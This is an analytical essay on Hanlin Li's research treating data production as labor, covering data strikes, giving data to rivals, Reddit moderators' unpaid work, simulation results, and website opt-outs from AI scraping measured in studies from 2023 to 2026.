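# Hanlin Li on Collective Action as a Check on the Power of AI Companies

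## Data as labor: where Li's argument begins

Hanlin Li is an assistant professor at the School of Information of the University of Texas at Austin. She studies how technology companies collect data from the public and make money from it. She completed her doctorate at Northwestern University in December 2022 and was a postdoctoral fellow at the University of California, Berkeley, from January 2023 until she moved to Austin that August. In her dissertation, *Democratizing Power in Tech*, Li (2022) proposed that we think of producing data as a form of labor. Her later work on artificial intelligence builds on that proposal.

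Chatbots such as ChatGPT and image generators such as Stable Diffusion learn from huge amounts of text and pictures, much of which people posted on the web for reasons of their own. Search engines learn from users' clicks. Li argues that the companies behind these systems depend on the public, which has almost no say in what they do, and that people who see their contributions as work can act together to change the terms, as workers have done with employers. In *A roadmap toward empowering the labor force behind AI*, Li, Vincent and colleagues (2023) write that hundreds of millions of people have, in effect, an unpaid side job producing content for AI models.

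Li writes "we" through most of her dissertation because colleagues helped with nearly all of the work. Her curriculum vitae (Li, 2025) lists her as first author of the papers that define data labor and measure the work of Reddit moderators. Her doctoral advisors, Brent Hecht and Stevie Chancellor, are among her co-authors on those papers, and Nicholas Vincent, now at Simon Fraser University, also co-authored the one defining data labor. Vincent is first author of two other papers central to the argument. *Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2020) described the influence people have over a company whose technology needs their data, and *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) extended the idea to negotiation with AI companies.

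The premise also predates the group's work. In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?*, Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues (2018) observed that companies usually treat user data as capital, something the company creates by watching willing people. They proposed treating it "at least partially" as labor, which they hoped would restore a working market for what users contribute. Eric Posner and Glen Weyl made a similar case in their book *Radical Markets* and suggested unions for data producers. *From Data Leverage to Data Co-Ops* (2022) frames the dispute as whether data is made by the firm that records it or by the person whose activity is recorded. Li sides with the economists on this, but she is at least as interested in influence over companies as in a price for data.

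### What counts as data labor

In *The Dimensions of Data Labor*, Li, Vincent and colleagues (2023) wrote that nobody had concretely defined "data labor," and offered the working definition "activities that produce digital records useful for capital generation." To count, an activity must create or improve data, and that data must help someone generate capital. The person doing it need not be paid or know that they are doing data labor.

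Labeling photographs for a computer vision company on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, clearly counts as data labor. Writing a Reddit post also counts, because the post brings Reddit readers and advertising and may later end up in a training dataset. So does clicking on a search result, because the click helps the search company improve its results, attract users and sell advertisements. Taking part in a paid psychology experiment on Mechanical Turk may not count, because academic research doesn't necessarily generate capital for anyone.

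A private mailing list is harder to classify. Its messages are digital records, but Li and colleagues leave it out because, they say, such private communication does not necessarily create capital. But if the host sold the archive to an AI developer, the members would then have performed data labor without doing anything differently. Much the same happened to people who published articles before there were language models to train on them. This is odd for a definition of labor, because we don't usually decide whether someone was working by looking at what a stranger later did with the result.

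The paper is ambiguous about census records. The authors list them among the products of data labor, but also say that data labor for public bodies may have no direct link to large-scale capital generation for firms. Counting census records because businesses profit from the published tables would leave hardly any record outside the definition. The authors avoid the problem by confining their argument to labor that benefits prominent technology companies.

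### Two kinds of power

Li and her co-authors take a distinction from earlier research on what "empowerment" means in computing. *Power-to* is a person's ability to do something, in this case to stop producing data or delete existing data. *Power-over* is the ability to get another party to do what it would not otherwise do. A woman who closes her Facebook account and has her records erased has exercised power-to, but Facebook carries on as before. If she and many others get Facebook to change how it uses data, they have power-over.

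Power-over depends on power-to, since a group can't credibly threaten to withhold data if its members have no way to withhold it. Li and colleagues therefore want legal or technical guarantees of deletion. These guarantees are not enough, because a large system learns from so many people that one person's departure changes neither its performance nor its revenue. The company has a reason to respond only when enough people act at once. Li and colleagues call this threshold "critical mass", a term from sociology, but don't put a number on it. It applies to each tactic they consider, whether people withhold data, corrupt it or give it to a competitor.

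### Six things that raise or lower a group's power

This definition of data labor covers both a professional photographer and a person looking up the weather, and no single strategy will suit both. The 2023 paper therefore describes data labor along six dimensions. The authors chose them by reading the literature and debating among themselves which distinctions mattered most, and they don't claim the list is complete.

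*Legibility* is whether people know that a system is capturing their labor. Someone who rates a restaurant on Yelp knows this, but someone who picks out images in a reCAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to tell people from bots, may not know that she is labeling them for a company. People who don't know they are doing this work lose power because they can't withhold it. But knowing isn't always enough to let people refuse. Crowdworkers, for example, sometimes complete tasks they find suspicious because they need the money.

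*End-use awareness* is whether people know how their data is ultimately used. A journalist knows that her article is on the newspaper's site, but may not know that a language model was trained on it. Awareness generally gives people more power, since they can then adjust what they contribute. Contributors to Wikidata, an open database related to Wikipedia, told researchers that they would lose motivation if their work were used mainly for profit. Li and colleagues admit the danger that people who learn where their contributions go may stop contributing to things the public needs, such as Wikipedia.

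The *collaboration requirement* can both help and hinder collective action. People who produce data together already have a network to organize through, but a member who leaves before the others may lose friends or damage a common project. Those who produce it alone can stop without letting anybody down, but they have no shared identity and no obvious way to find one another.

*Openness*, meaning how freely others can use the resulting data, mostly lowers the power of the people who produced it. A company that holds data privately can delete it on request, but once a public dataset is available for download, a deletion request will not reach every copy. Scraping, the automated copying of web content, has made almost everything published online more open, whatever its author wanted.

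*Replaceability* affects how much power a group has over a company, just as a translator of a rare language can charge more. A small group has some power if few people can supply what the company needs, but the group has to be much larger if anyone can. The company's plans also matter. Speakers of a language missing from the training data gain no power over a company that doesn't care whether its product works in that language.

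*Livelihood overlap* is whether people produce the data as part of their job. I would expect overlap to give those people more power, because labor law protects people at work, but the authors find it complicated. OpenAI scraped articles by journalists who worked for other firms, so any rights those journalists have against their employers do not apply to OpenAI. Overlap is mainly useful to activists for identifying where the harm is worst and whom to help first.

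Consider an illustrator who keeps a portfolio online and a volunteer who edits Wikipedia.

| Dimension | Illustrator | Wikipedia editor |
|---|---|---|
| Legibility | High: she knows that she is publishing | High: she knows that the site keeps her edits |
| End-use awareness | Low before image generators appeared, higher since the artists' protests | Often partial: she may not know which search engines or models use her edits |
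| Collaboration | Low: she can stop freely but has to find allies | High: she has allies but would pay a social cost for leaving alone |
| Openness | She may hold the copyright, yet scrapers can copy the portfolio | Maximal: the license invites reuse |
| Replaceability | Low for a distinctive style, high for generic images | High for fixing typos, low for rare knowledge or languages |
| Livelihood overlap | High: a model may compete for her commissions | Usually none |

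The illustrator has more reason to fight and a better claim to control her work, while the editor is better organized but has almost no way to keep a company out. The framework doesn't weight its dimensions, so it can't be used to decide whether the illustrator or the editor has more power. It is more useful for working out what each of them lacks. The illustrator needs colleagues, and the editor needs some means of influence other than exclusion. Neither can easily recall a copy that a company already has. Li and her co-authors discuss this separately as "shelf life," arguing that data that stays useful for years weakens the people who made it.

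### Pricing the work of Reddit moderators

In *Measuring the Monetary Value of Online Volunteer Work*, Li, Hecht and Chancellor (2022) studied the value of the unpaid labor that Reddit depends on. Volunteer moderators on the site remove posts, ban users and set rules for communities organized by topic. Outsiders see little of this work. In a companion study of the same communities, *All That's Happening behind the Scenes* (2022), they found that removing comments, the task most visible to users, may make up as little as 2 percent of the human labor.

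The researchers therefore needed Reddit's private logs of moderators' actions. They obtained logs for 126 communities, 84 of which already published theirs through a bot. After discarding automated accounts, they had more than 800,000 actions by over 900 people. The logs show only when each action ended, so the researchers measured the gap between one action and the next. If a moderator approved a post at noon and banned a user forty seconds later, the ban counted as forty seconds of work. A gap of more than a minute started a new streak, and the researchers assigned the first action in each streak that moderator's median time for that type of action.

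They then fitted a statistical model relating time worked to publicly visible activity, using data from 378 active moderators, and applied it to the 21,522 active moderators they had identified across the site. This gave an estimate of 466 hours of work a day in total in 2020. A rougher check by a different method gave a range of 359 to 611 hours. They priced the work at $20 an hour, the median rate asked by 31 content moderators in the United States on UpWork, a freelance marketplace. At that rate, 466 hours a day come to $3.4 million a year, or about 3 percent of Reddit's 2019 revenue.

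The $3.4 million figure is a minimum only at the wage it assumes, though people often quote it with "at least" in front. The hours are a deliberate underestimate, since the logs omit private messages to users, debates among moderators and the writing of moderation bots. But the same hours would cost $1.0 million at the median rate for UpWork moderators in the Philippines and $4.4 million at the American mean.

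More basically, a replacement wage measures what Reddit would have to pay somebody else for the same hours, not what Reddit earns from them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the advertising revenue gained by removing a harmful post is unknown and perhaps unknowable. The volunteers' work could be worth far more to Reddit than the wage bill if communities would collapse without moderators who know them. It could also be worth less if Reddit would never have bought all those hours or could automate some of them. Three percent of revenue is also not obviously a large subsidy. A skeptic could cite the same study to argue that Reddit could afford to replace its volunteers, although Li and colleagues doubt that hired moderators could replace them entirely.

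For Li's argument, the distribution of the work may matter more than its price. A tenth of the moderators in the sample did 68 percent of the work. The authors infer that a small group might have unusual bargaining strength, but they worry about whether it would represent the other moderators.

### Objections to calling it labor

Most people would agree that moderators work, but it is less clear whether clicking and scrolling count as labor. Julian Jonker, a scholar of business ethics at the University of Pennsylvania, has examined this question most closely. In *Is Data Labor?*, Jonker (2024) ultimately supports regulating data as labor, but he sets out the case against it fairly.

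One objection is that data belongs in some other economic category. Jonker reports that the social theorist Shoshana Zuboff denies that users' contributions are labor, because nobody pays for them, and describes users as a source of raw material. Others regard data as capital and users as investors. *Data Leverage* answers the point about pay by comparing users' contributions to housework, which people also overlooked and undervalued even though it was labor. Users do get something in return, usually a free or cheap service. Li grants this in her dissertation and says only that it is unclear whether the exchange is symmetric, which does not show that it is unfair.

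The by-product version of the objection is harder to answer. In *Are We Horses?*, Kim and Vincent (2026) ask whether people online are more like workers or like horses that leave manure behind. It seems to me that Li's two tests can't distinguish labor from a by-product, because a by-product can also help generate capital. Kim and Vincent settle for calling everyday clicking a "thin form of labor" and argue that the real issue is whether the terms are fair. Vincent takes this position with a co-author other than Li, and it is probably safer than Li's own.

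Browsing also doesn't feel like work. Jonker imagines an investment analyst who plays a video game to relax and a professional player who practices the same maneuver. Only the professional can tell the family that dinner has to wait because of work. On the ordinary conception, work is important and takes effort, and a search query mostly lacks both qualities. One reply, based on Li's framework, is that much data labor is illegible, so people don't experience it as labor. Casilli (2025), in *Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence*, adds that platforms often disguise users' contributions as casual activity or consumption. This explains why people might overlook their contribution, but it doesn't show that contributing takes any effort.

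Jonker has a better reply, which asks why the law protects workers rather than what work feels like. The law protects them largely because an employer can do without any one worker more easily than the worker can do without a wage. Users are in a similar position with platforms. He uses the same point against the capital view. Investors mainly need protection from being kept in the dark, and disclosure helps with that, but a user who understands every term of service still can't negotiate any of them. If he is right, the transparency that Li and her co-authors make the first milestone will do little until people can also bargain.

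That leaves the objection that a single person's data is worth almost nothing. Jonker puts its marginal value to a platform very close to zero, and Li and colleagues concede that the monetary value of a data point is "largely nebulous and speculative." They suggest that some people should seek, instead of payment, a say in how companies design automation. The objection seems to me strong against individual payments but much weaker against collective action, because a whole dataset is worth more than the sum of what the company would lose if each person left alone. A platform can do without any one user's records but would have nothing to learn from if it lost them all. Li's argument depends on the loss becoming serious at some number of people that a campaign could recruit.

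## Withholding data and giving it to a rival

Whether a campaign could recruit enough people depends on how much worse a system gets as they leave. In March 2021, Vincent, Li and colleagues presented *Data Leverage*, which sets out what people can do with their data and how large a group each action needs. By their definition, a group exerts data leverage when it harms a company's technology or helps a competitor's, or threatens to do either.

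In a *data strike*, people withhold new data or delete old data, but they can keep using the service. An Amazon customer can go on buying things but stop rating them, and a Facebook user can ignore sponsored posts while still writing to relatives. In *conscious data contribution*, people give data to an organization they prefer, either by using its product or by downloading their records from the incumbent and handing them over. They can keep using the incumbent's service too, because two companies can use the same data at once.

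The paper also discusses supplying harmful data to make a system perform badly. Vincent, Li and colleagues call this tactic inherently deceptive and possibly illegal, and warn that it could hurt people who rely on the system for needs such as accessibility or medical decisions.

| | Barriers to entry | Legal and ethical problems | Likely impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data strike | Moderate: changing habits is hard, and strikers get worse service | Lower: deletion needs privacy law, and some systems do good | Moderate: little from a small group, potentially a great deal from a large one |
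| Conscious data contribution | Lower: people can keep their current services | Moderate: it may improve a harmful technology or expose other people's data | Moderate: a small group can achieve a lot, and later contributors add less |
| Deliberately harmful data | Higher | Higher: deceptive and possibly illegal | Moderate |

The authors rated the tactics using their own judgment and gave each the same overall mark for impact, so the choice between striking and contributing depends mostly on how many people a campaign has. Northwestern University's *What if we could check Big Tech?* (2021), a plain-language account of the framework, illustrates this with search engines. A strike big enough to bring down a large search engine may be too hard to organize, but the same group could give a competing engine a real boost.

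### Why the same people matter more to a newcomer

According to *Data Leverage*, about 20 percent of a system's users could, by giving their data to a competitor, help it reach around 80 percent of the best possible performance. If the same people withheld their data from the original company instead, its system would perform almost as well as before. Each additional portion of data improves a system less than the one before, so the same data helps a newcomer more than it helps a company that already has plenty. A film recommender, for example, learns a lot from its first thousand users but very little from its millionth, whose tastes resemble those of earlier users.

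Suppose that performance = (share of users)^0.14, where 1 is the performance of a system with everyone's data. This curve is only an illustration, with an exponent chosen to fit the 20 percent figure.

- If 20 percent of users strike, the incumbent keeps 0.8 of its data and performs at 0.8^0.14 = 0.97. It has lost about 3 percent.
- If 50 percent strike, it performs at 0.5^0.14 = 0.91, a loss of about 9 percent.
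- If 20 percent give their data to a newcomer that had none, the newcomer performs at 0.2^0.14 = 0.80.

Only newcomers get this advantage. If a rival already had 20 percent of the data and received another 20 percent, it would rise from 80 to 88. The curve also doesn't account for differences between users. If the few speakers of a small language withdrew their data, a translation system might lose the ability to translate it while its average score hardly changed.

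### What the simulations found

The 20 percent figure comes from simulations by Vincent and Hecht (2021), in *Can “Conscious Data Contribution” Help Users to Exert “Data Leverage” Against Technology Companies?*, on which Li was not an author. They imagined a large company with a full dataset and a small company that received data from between 1 and 50 percent of users. Both companies trained the same kind of model on each of four tasks: predicting film ratings, recommending items on Pinterest, classifying pictures and detecting toxic comments. To compare the tasks, Vincent and Hecht calculated

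(small company's score − baseline) ÷ (large company's score − baseline),

where the baseline is roughly what a system manages with very little data. If the baseline is 50 percent accuracy, the large company reaches 100 and the small one reaches 70, then the small company has covered 20 of the 50 points, or 40 percent of the distance.

When 10 percent of users contributed data, the small company closed 80 percent of the performance gap on the Pinterest task. On the other three tasks, 20 percent of users were enough to do the same. For film ratings, this matched the state of the art in 2008. Adding a strike, in which contributors also deleted their data from the large company, made little difference. It closed the gap by at most 5 more percentage points when 30 percent of users took part, and at most 9 when half did.

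These results are for people who had given the small company their data. Vincent and Hecht also tested the recommenders on new and anonymous users. For them the curve became a straight line, because a system can't personalize results for someone it has no data on. A rival with data from a fifth of the public would serve that fifth well but give everyone else generic recommendations until they supplied data too, which is a serious handicap for a company trying to grow.

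Twenty percent of the film dataset's 72,000 users is about 14,000 people, but 20 percent of a billion users is 200 million. A real newcomer might need a much smaller share than that, since a model's performance depends on how much data it has, not on its share of a larger pool. The simulations don't show how many people would need to give the newcomer their data.

Two years earlier, Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019), in *Data Strikes*, had simulated strikes in which no data went to a rival, using datasets of 1 million and 20 million film ratings. They deleted the strikers' ratings, retrained the recommender and counted how many of the films people liked appeared at the top of their lists. Strikers could still use the service but saw films ranked by average rating.

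With 30 percent of users on strike, the smaller system lost about half of the benefit of personalization and the larger one lost 37 percent. Users who hadn't joined lost 25.4 percent of that benefit on the smaller system but only 4.2 percent on the larger, where nearly all of the damage fell on the strikers themselves. On the larger system, 77 percent of users had to strike to hurt the others as badly as the 30 percent strike did on the smaller one.

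A boycott, in which people also stopped using the service, did far more than a strike. On the smaller system, a 30 percent strike reduced the share of liked films that the recommender found from 77.4 to 76.7 percent, while a 30 percent boycott reduced it to 53.9 percent. Vincent and colleagues reply that small differences in recommendations can be worth a great deal, citing Netflix's figure of $1 billion for the value of personalization. Even so, the comparison is awkward for anyone who regards data as the public's main source of power, because losing customers hurt the company much more in these simulations than losing only their data.

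Targeted strikes, by contrast, did more harm to users who resembled the strikers. When half of the women in the smaller dataset went on strike, recommendations deteriorated about four times as much for the remaining women as for other users. For users under 18, the ratio was nine. The absolute changes were all below half a percent, but they suggest that a group with distinctive tastes can damage one part of a service. Potential strikers may refuse to join, however, because the damage falls mainly on people like them.

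### Who would take part

Vincent and colleagues thought a strike by 30 percent of users was realistic because about that share of consumers had boycotted a product, or deliberately bought one, for political reasons. At Netflix, a strike of that size would have involved about 55 million subscribers at the time, according to Quartz's *Is it time for Netflix subscribers to go on strike?*.

Li's own survey, *How Do People Change Their Technology Use in Protest?* (Li, Vincent and colleagues, 2019), asked 398 American internet users about Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft. Li and Vincent contributed equally to the study. Thirty percent of respondents said they had stopped or changed their use of at least one company's products because they disapproved of its values or actions. Another 19 percent weren't protesting but were interested in doing so, for a total of 48 percent after rounding.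 *Data Leverage* later reported that half of respondents were interested in protesting, but the survey reaches that level only by including people who were already protesting.

The reasons people gave support Li's view that the public objects to how companies use its data. Active protesters most often mentioned companies profiting from user data, followed closely by privacy. But the 30 percent was spread over five companies. Eighteen percent of respondents were protesting against Facebook and only 5 percent against Google, so no company faced anything like the strike in the simulations. The total also includes people who kept using a product with an ad blocker, who could have been acting alone. Active protesters' most common difficulty was losing social connections, while a major obstacle for those who hadn't started was the lack of an alternative product.

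Li had already tried to remove some of these obstacles. In *Out of Site*, Li, Alarcon and colleagues (2018) built a browser extension that carries out a boycott on the user's behalf. When someone who had joined a campaign against the retailer Hobby Lobby searched for the store on Google, the extension hid the store's own pages, so the results showed mostly its competitors. On Amazon, it hid or flagged products from companies the campaign targeted.

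The researchers tested the tool for 18 days with 42 members of two boycott communities, then tested an improved version for four weeks with 26 of those people and 19 new ones. The extension affected hundreds of web pages and sent some traffic to competitors. But some participants exempted Amazon from the boycott or found ways around the block. The participants already belonged to boycott campaigns, so the wider public would probably make more exceptions. *Out of Site* studied a consumer boycott, so its results are more useful for working out how to coordinate a data strike than for predicting what one would achieve.

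### Costs, free riders and old data

People who join a data strike get worse service immediately, for a change that may never come. MIT Technology Review's *How to poison the data that Big Tech uses to surveil you* (2021) describes a woman who spent six miserable weeks trying to do without the tech giants, which didn't notice. A data strike is easier on participants than a boycott because they keep access to the service, but the simulations suggest that it also achieves less.

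People also have an incentive to let others do the striking, because if a company improves its privacy policy, for example, even those who did nothing benefit. Li and colleagues designed *Out of Site* to counter this by showing each user's contribution next to the group's progress. Early on, however, a visible count can discourage people by revealing how few have joined, so the researchers included their pilot testers' activity in the first totals. Giving data to a rival has an advantage here, because Vincent and Hecht's results show that a personalized service works well only for people who have supplied their own data. Nobody can get the full benefit of such a service without contributing. This wouldn't help with a chatbot that answers everyone equally well.

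Deleting data doesn't undo what a model has already learned from it. *Data Leverage* describes keeping such a model as "data laundering" and calls for deletion laws that cover models as well as records. There is some precedent. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission forced a company to delete customers' photos along with the facial recognition models it had trained on them. But that company had violated people's privacy, and the case didn't give strikers in general a right to have a model retrained. Without such a right, a strike mainly affects future systems, and the company can wait it out with the models it already has.

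A rival needs money as well as data. Vincent and Hecht chose models that were cheap enough to retrain many times, and they acknowledge that some models may be too expensive for any newcomer. *Data Leverage* makes the same point about GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI trained partly on Wikipedia and Reddit. Anyone could use much of that material, but few could afford the computing power to train on it. Better Wikipedia articles may therefore help the richest companies most. A strike on Wikipedia would not solve this, because it would hurt readers all over the world and small developers as well as the intended target. Vincent, Li and colleagues conclude that most strikes on shared resources would do more harm than good.

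### When contributors leave without a strike

A more basic challenge is that contributors may be losing power as AI improves. Wachs, Röseler and colleagues cite the idea of data leverage in *Good Question!*, an April 2026 article about the programming question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, but they reply that in practice "the leverage runs in the other direction."

Stack Overflow should be a good place to find data leverage, because the network it belongs to supplies about 3.4 times as much text as Wikipedia to The Pile, a widely used collection for training language models. But its activity, which had been declining for years, fell sharply after ChatGPT was released in November 2022. A likely reason is that programmers could now ask a chatbot that had learned from sites like this. AI developers kept the old answers, while the site lost visitors who would have written new ones.

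Wachs and colleagues also cite a study of Unsplash, a site for sharing photographs. Photographers there uploaded less and left at higher rates after their pictures were included in an AI training dataset. This is closer to a data strike, since they seem to have been reacting to the use of their work. Neither case shows a company making a concession. People who leave separately make no demand that a company could meet, and the company already has their earlier work by the time they leave.

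Programming communities on Reddit, which have stronger social ties, had no comparable fall in contributions. That is mildly encouraging for Li, because people who know one another are easier to organize. But a drop in contributions gives contributors leverage only if it hurts the company and the company believes that changing its behavior would bring people back.

Whether withholding data hurts AI companies depends on how much new public data they still need. They can train on synthetic data, which other models generate. They can also use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever scores well. If a computer can check the results, for example by running tests on a program, the model can practice without new forum posts. However, these methods usually start from a model that has already learned from human writing, and they don't by themselves provide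 information about last week's events or what patients have begun to complain about. Wachs and colleagues consider it an open question whether AI will always need fresh human content. If developers have good substitutes, a strike over general web text looks weaker, but they may still need other kinds of human data.

### Switching chatbots in 2026

Vincent (2026), in *A Short Guide to Data Strikes and Conscious Data Contribution*, accepts much of this. He writes that larger training sets have made it harder than ever for a strike to damage a model's general abilities. He also expects AI companies to turn to synthetic data, licensed data and private collections, but thinks this "just pushes leverage toward scarce data," such as specialist knowledge and the judgments that developers use to evaluate their models. As companies use general-purpose models in more fields, they will encounter more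 subjects on which only a handful of people can tell whether an answer is right.

This is plausible, but it changes who has power. Data leverage was originally appealing because it seemed available to almost everyone. A radiologist who can spot a model's subtle mistakes is hard to replace and can probably charge for the work. Someone who contributes only ordinary searches and posts gains nothing from the radiologist's position unless the two bargain together.

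Changing providers has become easier for everyone. Conversations with a chatbot are mostly text, which users can export, and some services let people use several companies' models through one interface. Companies may try to keep customers with features that remember their preferences, but Vincent suggests that a capable AI agent could help a user move those memories elsewhere. He recommends that people refuse by default to let companies train on their chats, save the valuable ones, and alternate between products so that leaving stays easy.

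Vincent was writing during a public reaction to events involving OpenAI, Anthropic and US public bodies. A boycott called QuitGPT urged people to abandon OpenAI's ChatGPT and by its own count had 1.5 million participants, while use of Anthropic's Claude seemed to surge. He calls these "pretty noisy signals." The participant count doesn't measure lost revenue or any change in the quality of a model. If a service had 500 million users and 1.5 million withdrew their data, the loss in performance on the illustrative curve would be about 0.04 percent. Any pressure on OpenAI would have come mainly from canceled subscriptions and bad publicity.

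Anthropic also differed from the kind of newcomer that Vincent and Hecht had simulated. It was already a leading developer with a great deal of data, so additional conversations would probably have improved its models much less than a small competitor's. Moving from one large company to another can still reward the one whose conduct people prefer, but it does little to create new competitors, which was the original appeal of conscious data contribution.

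Vincent also suggests that people consider publishing less on the open internet, or publishing under stricter licenses, until the rules on scraping are clearer. This might preserve some bargaining power, but it would also leave less for other people to read, a loss that Stack Overflow's users already face.

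## Creator opt-outs and the disputes over scraping

Li (2023) had objected to this trade-off in *Data Scraping Makes AI Systems Possible, but at Whose Expense?*, a July 2023 op-ed for the website Tech Policy Press. Li wrote that people who produce data must either stop sharing their work with the public or let companies do what they like with it. Some fan fiction writers had just chosen to stop sharing. When they learned that AI companies had scraped their work, they deleted the stories and flooded their pages with irrelevant text. Readers lost the stories, but any company that had already copied them kept its copies.

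Three artists sued AI firms for using their work without consent, and researchers offered Glaze, a tool meant to stop image generators from learning an artist's style. Li welcomed such tools as short-term fixes but found *stewardship* missing. By this she seems to mean that somebody looks after data on behalf of its producers and gives them a say in how companies reuse it. She also wanted stewards to consider whose perspectives a dataset represents. BookCorpus, a collection used to train language models, contains many romance novels, and Li blames the stereotyped language in such collections for some of the models' biases. A right to refuse wouldn't fix those biases, and could make them worse if some groups refuse more often than others.

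Earlier in 2023, Vincent and Li had described four options for the public in *ChatGPT Stole Your Work*, an op-ed for WIRED: direct action, such as withholding data; regulatory action, such as pressing for data protection rules; legal action, such as lawsuits; and market action, such as demanding models trained only on the work of consenting creators. Opting out is a mild form of direct action, but it depends on the other three because a company needs a reason to honor the request.

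### How an opt-out works

An illustrator who wants to keep her online portfolio out of training datasets can, if she runs her own website, add a file called robots.txt, which compliant crawlers read before copying anything. The file names each crawler she wants to exclude, such as OpenAI's GPTBot or CCBot, which belongs to Common Crawl, a nonprofit web archive that many developers use. She has to know every crawler's name, and compliance is voluntary. The format, which dates from 1995, specifies which crawlers may visit a site but not how the pages may be used. In 2025 the internet company Cloudflare introduced an additional line that lets site owners allow search engines but refuse AI training.

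She can also write terms of service as detailed as she likes, for instance allowing academic research but forbidding commercial training. These may give her grounds to sue, but most crawlers ignore them. A third option is a registry, a central list of works whose owners refuse training. A registry could cover copies of her pictures on websites she doesn't control, if developers check their datasets against it.

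None of this removes copies that people have already made. C4, a popular text dataset built from Common Crawl, dates from April 2019, so a website that blocked CCBot in 2023 may still be in it. The image dataset CommonPool instead provides links to its 12.8 billion captioned pictures, which each new user has to download. If the illustrator takes a picture down, later users will find a dead link, but earlier users keep their copies.

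In their 2023 paper on data labor, Li and her co-authors treat opting out as a step toward opting in, where a company needs creators' consent before using their work. An opt-out lets an illustrator withhold their own pictures ("power-to") but gives them no power over the company ("power-over"), because it can train on other people's pictures instead.

### What websites refused in 2023 and 2024

In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) measured how many websites were trying to refuse scraping. Li was one of the paper's eight advisors. The team combined the nearly 4,000 largest sites from C4 and two similar datasets with a random sample of 10,000 others. They used an internet archive to track each site's robots.txt file and terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024.

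Refusals rose steeply in mid-2023, just after OpenAI and Google introduced crawler names that sites could use to refuse AI training. By April 2024, about 5 percent of the text in C4 came from sites whose robots.txt completely excluded at least one AI-related crawler, compared with about 1 percent a year earlier. Among the largest and best-maintained sites in C4, the share was over 28 percent. The share rose most for news sites, from 3 percent of their text to nearly 45 percent.

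Terms of service restricted far more, about 45 percent of C4. That figure includes terms that ban crawling of any kind, and terms that mention generative AI became common only in 2024, so it doesn't show that nearly half the web had refused AI training. It is also extrapolated from a sample, with a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. In the robots.txt figures, a site counts as restricted even if it blocks only one organization. C4's leading sites blocked OpenAI from 26 percent of their text, but Meta from only 4 percent.

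The gap between 5 and 45 percent matters because a crawler will probably not detect a ban that appears in a site's terms but not in robots.txt. If the ban appears only in robots.txt, the owner may have nothing to enforce in court. Some owners tried to block a crawler but got its name wrong. Longpre and colleagues found that 4.5 percent of sites excluded "anthropic-ai" or "claude-web", neither of which Anthropic recognizes, without excluding its actual crawler, ClaudeBot.

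### Who sets the signal

These figures reflect decisions by website owners, who often didn't make the content on their sites. Someone who posts on Reddit can't edit Reddit's robots.txt, and the site might block or admit crawlers against its contributors' wishes. Li's statement that there was "no way to prevent companies from scraping" was therefore close to the truth for contributors, though it overlooked the limited control that site owners had.

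Many website owners don't make the decision either. In *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) examined 3.4 million Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German websites in October 2026. Only 0.7 percent of German sites and 3.8 percent of Czech sites opted out of AI training, with the other countries in between. Lawenda compared the sites' files with templates from web hosting companies and found that default settings accounted for 15 to 78 percent of the opt-outs, depending on the country.

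Most of the Czech opt-outs came from Shoptet, which provides software for online shops. In late summer 2026, it appears to have added a line to its customers' robots.txt files that allows search but disallows AI training. About 60 percent of its Czech shops now have the line. Without Shoptet, the Czech opt-out rate would fall from 3.8 to 0.8 percent. When owners have to turn on an opt-out themselves, as with Cloudflare's ready-made file, no more than 2.1 percent do.

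The low opt-out rates don't show that people are content. Some owners may not know about the setting, and others may want chatbots to find them. In a survey by Loakman and Lin (2026), *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, 90 percent of 212 members of the public and 64 percent of 76 AI researchers and developers opposed training on copyrighted work without explicit consent. This was a convenience sample, mostly from Europe, and answering a survey takes less effort than editing a website. Still, given how many people objected, not opting out is poor evidence of consent, which supports Li's preference for opt-in.

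Shoptet's customers can change the setting, but it's doubtful whether leaving it alone counts as a choice, and Lawenda notes that the law hasn't settled this. The Czech result is still encouraging for campaigners, because persuading one software company to change a default could achieve more than persuading thousands of shopkeepers one at a time. But campaigners would then depend on that company, which could reverse the setting just as quickly.

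### Whether companies take notice

A refusal is useful only if the people collecting data look for it. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, searched part of the CommonPool dataset for copyright notices in captions, pictures and picture metadata. They estimate that the full dataset contains at least 122 million English-captioned items with a copyright notice. Of the items from the 50 domains that supplied the most pictures, 60 percent came from sites whose terms prohibited scraping.

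A photographer might claim copyright and still be happy to license a picture for training, so a copyright notice isn't necessarily a refusal. The terms against scraping are better evidence that the collectors ignored people's wishes, and watermarks fall between the two as evidence. Lee and colleagues checked 955 pictures by hand and found watermarks on 106, or 11 percent. The best of the four detectors they tried on these pictures found 59 percent of the watermarks, so even a developer who wanted to respect watermarks would miss many of them. About half of that detector's alarms were false.

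Common Crawl seems to comply with robots.txt, but other crawlers are less reliable. In a random sample of Slovak sites from the national registry, Lawenda found that 2.75 percent of those absent from Common Crawl's recent archives blocked its crawler, compared with 0.35 percent of those present. Lawenda also cites Kim and colleagues, who reported in 2025 that scrapers respect robots.txt selectively. Longpre and colleagues wrote in 2024 that publishers had accused several AI developers of bypassing it.

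Longpre and colleagues suspect that part of the dispute concerns the difference between collecting pages for training and fetching them when a user asks a chatbot about the news. A company may stop the first but continue the second. OpenAI uses differently named crawlers for these purposes, so a publisher who blocks only GPTBot has not blocked live browsing. The publisher can reasonably feel cheated even though the company can say it respected the opt-out.

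### Mass blocking as collective action

Thousands of websites blocked AI crawlers within a year. This resembled a data strike, but in most cases nobody organized it, so companies faced no common demand. The same was true when programmers drifted away from Stack Overflow. News publishers are the nearest exception, because they have similar interests and the large ones are few enough to coordinate. Contributors to a site that blocks crawlers are not on strike, because the site's owner made the decision.

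It is also unclear whether the blocking hurt AI companies much. If the illustrative curve used earlier for data strikes also applied to text, losing 5 percent of the data would reduce performance by about 0.7 percent. The loss of recent news and discussion is more serious than this average suggests. Longpre and colleagues expected datasets that respect the restrictions to become older and less varied. Old archives can't replace recent material, so blocking should give publishers more influence over products that need current information than over a model's general abilities.

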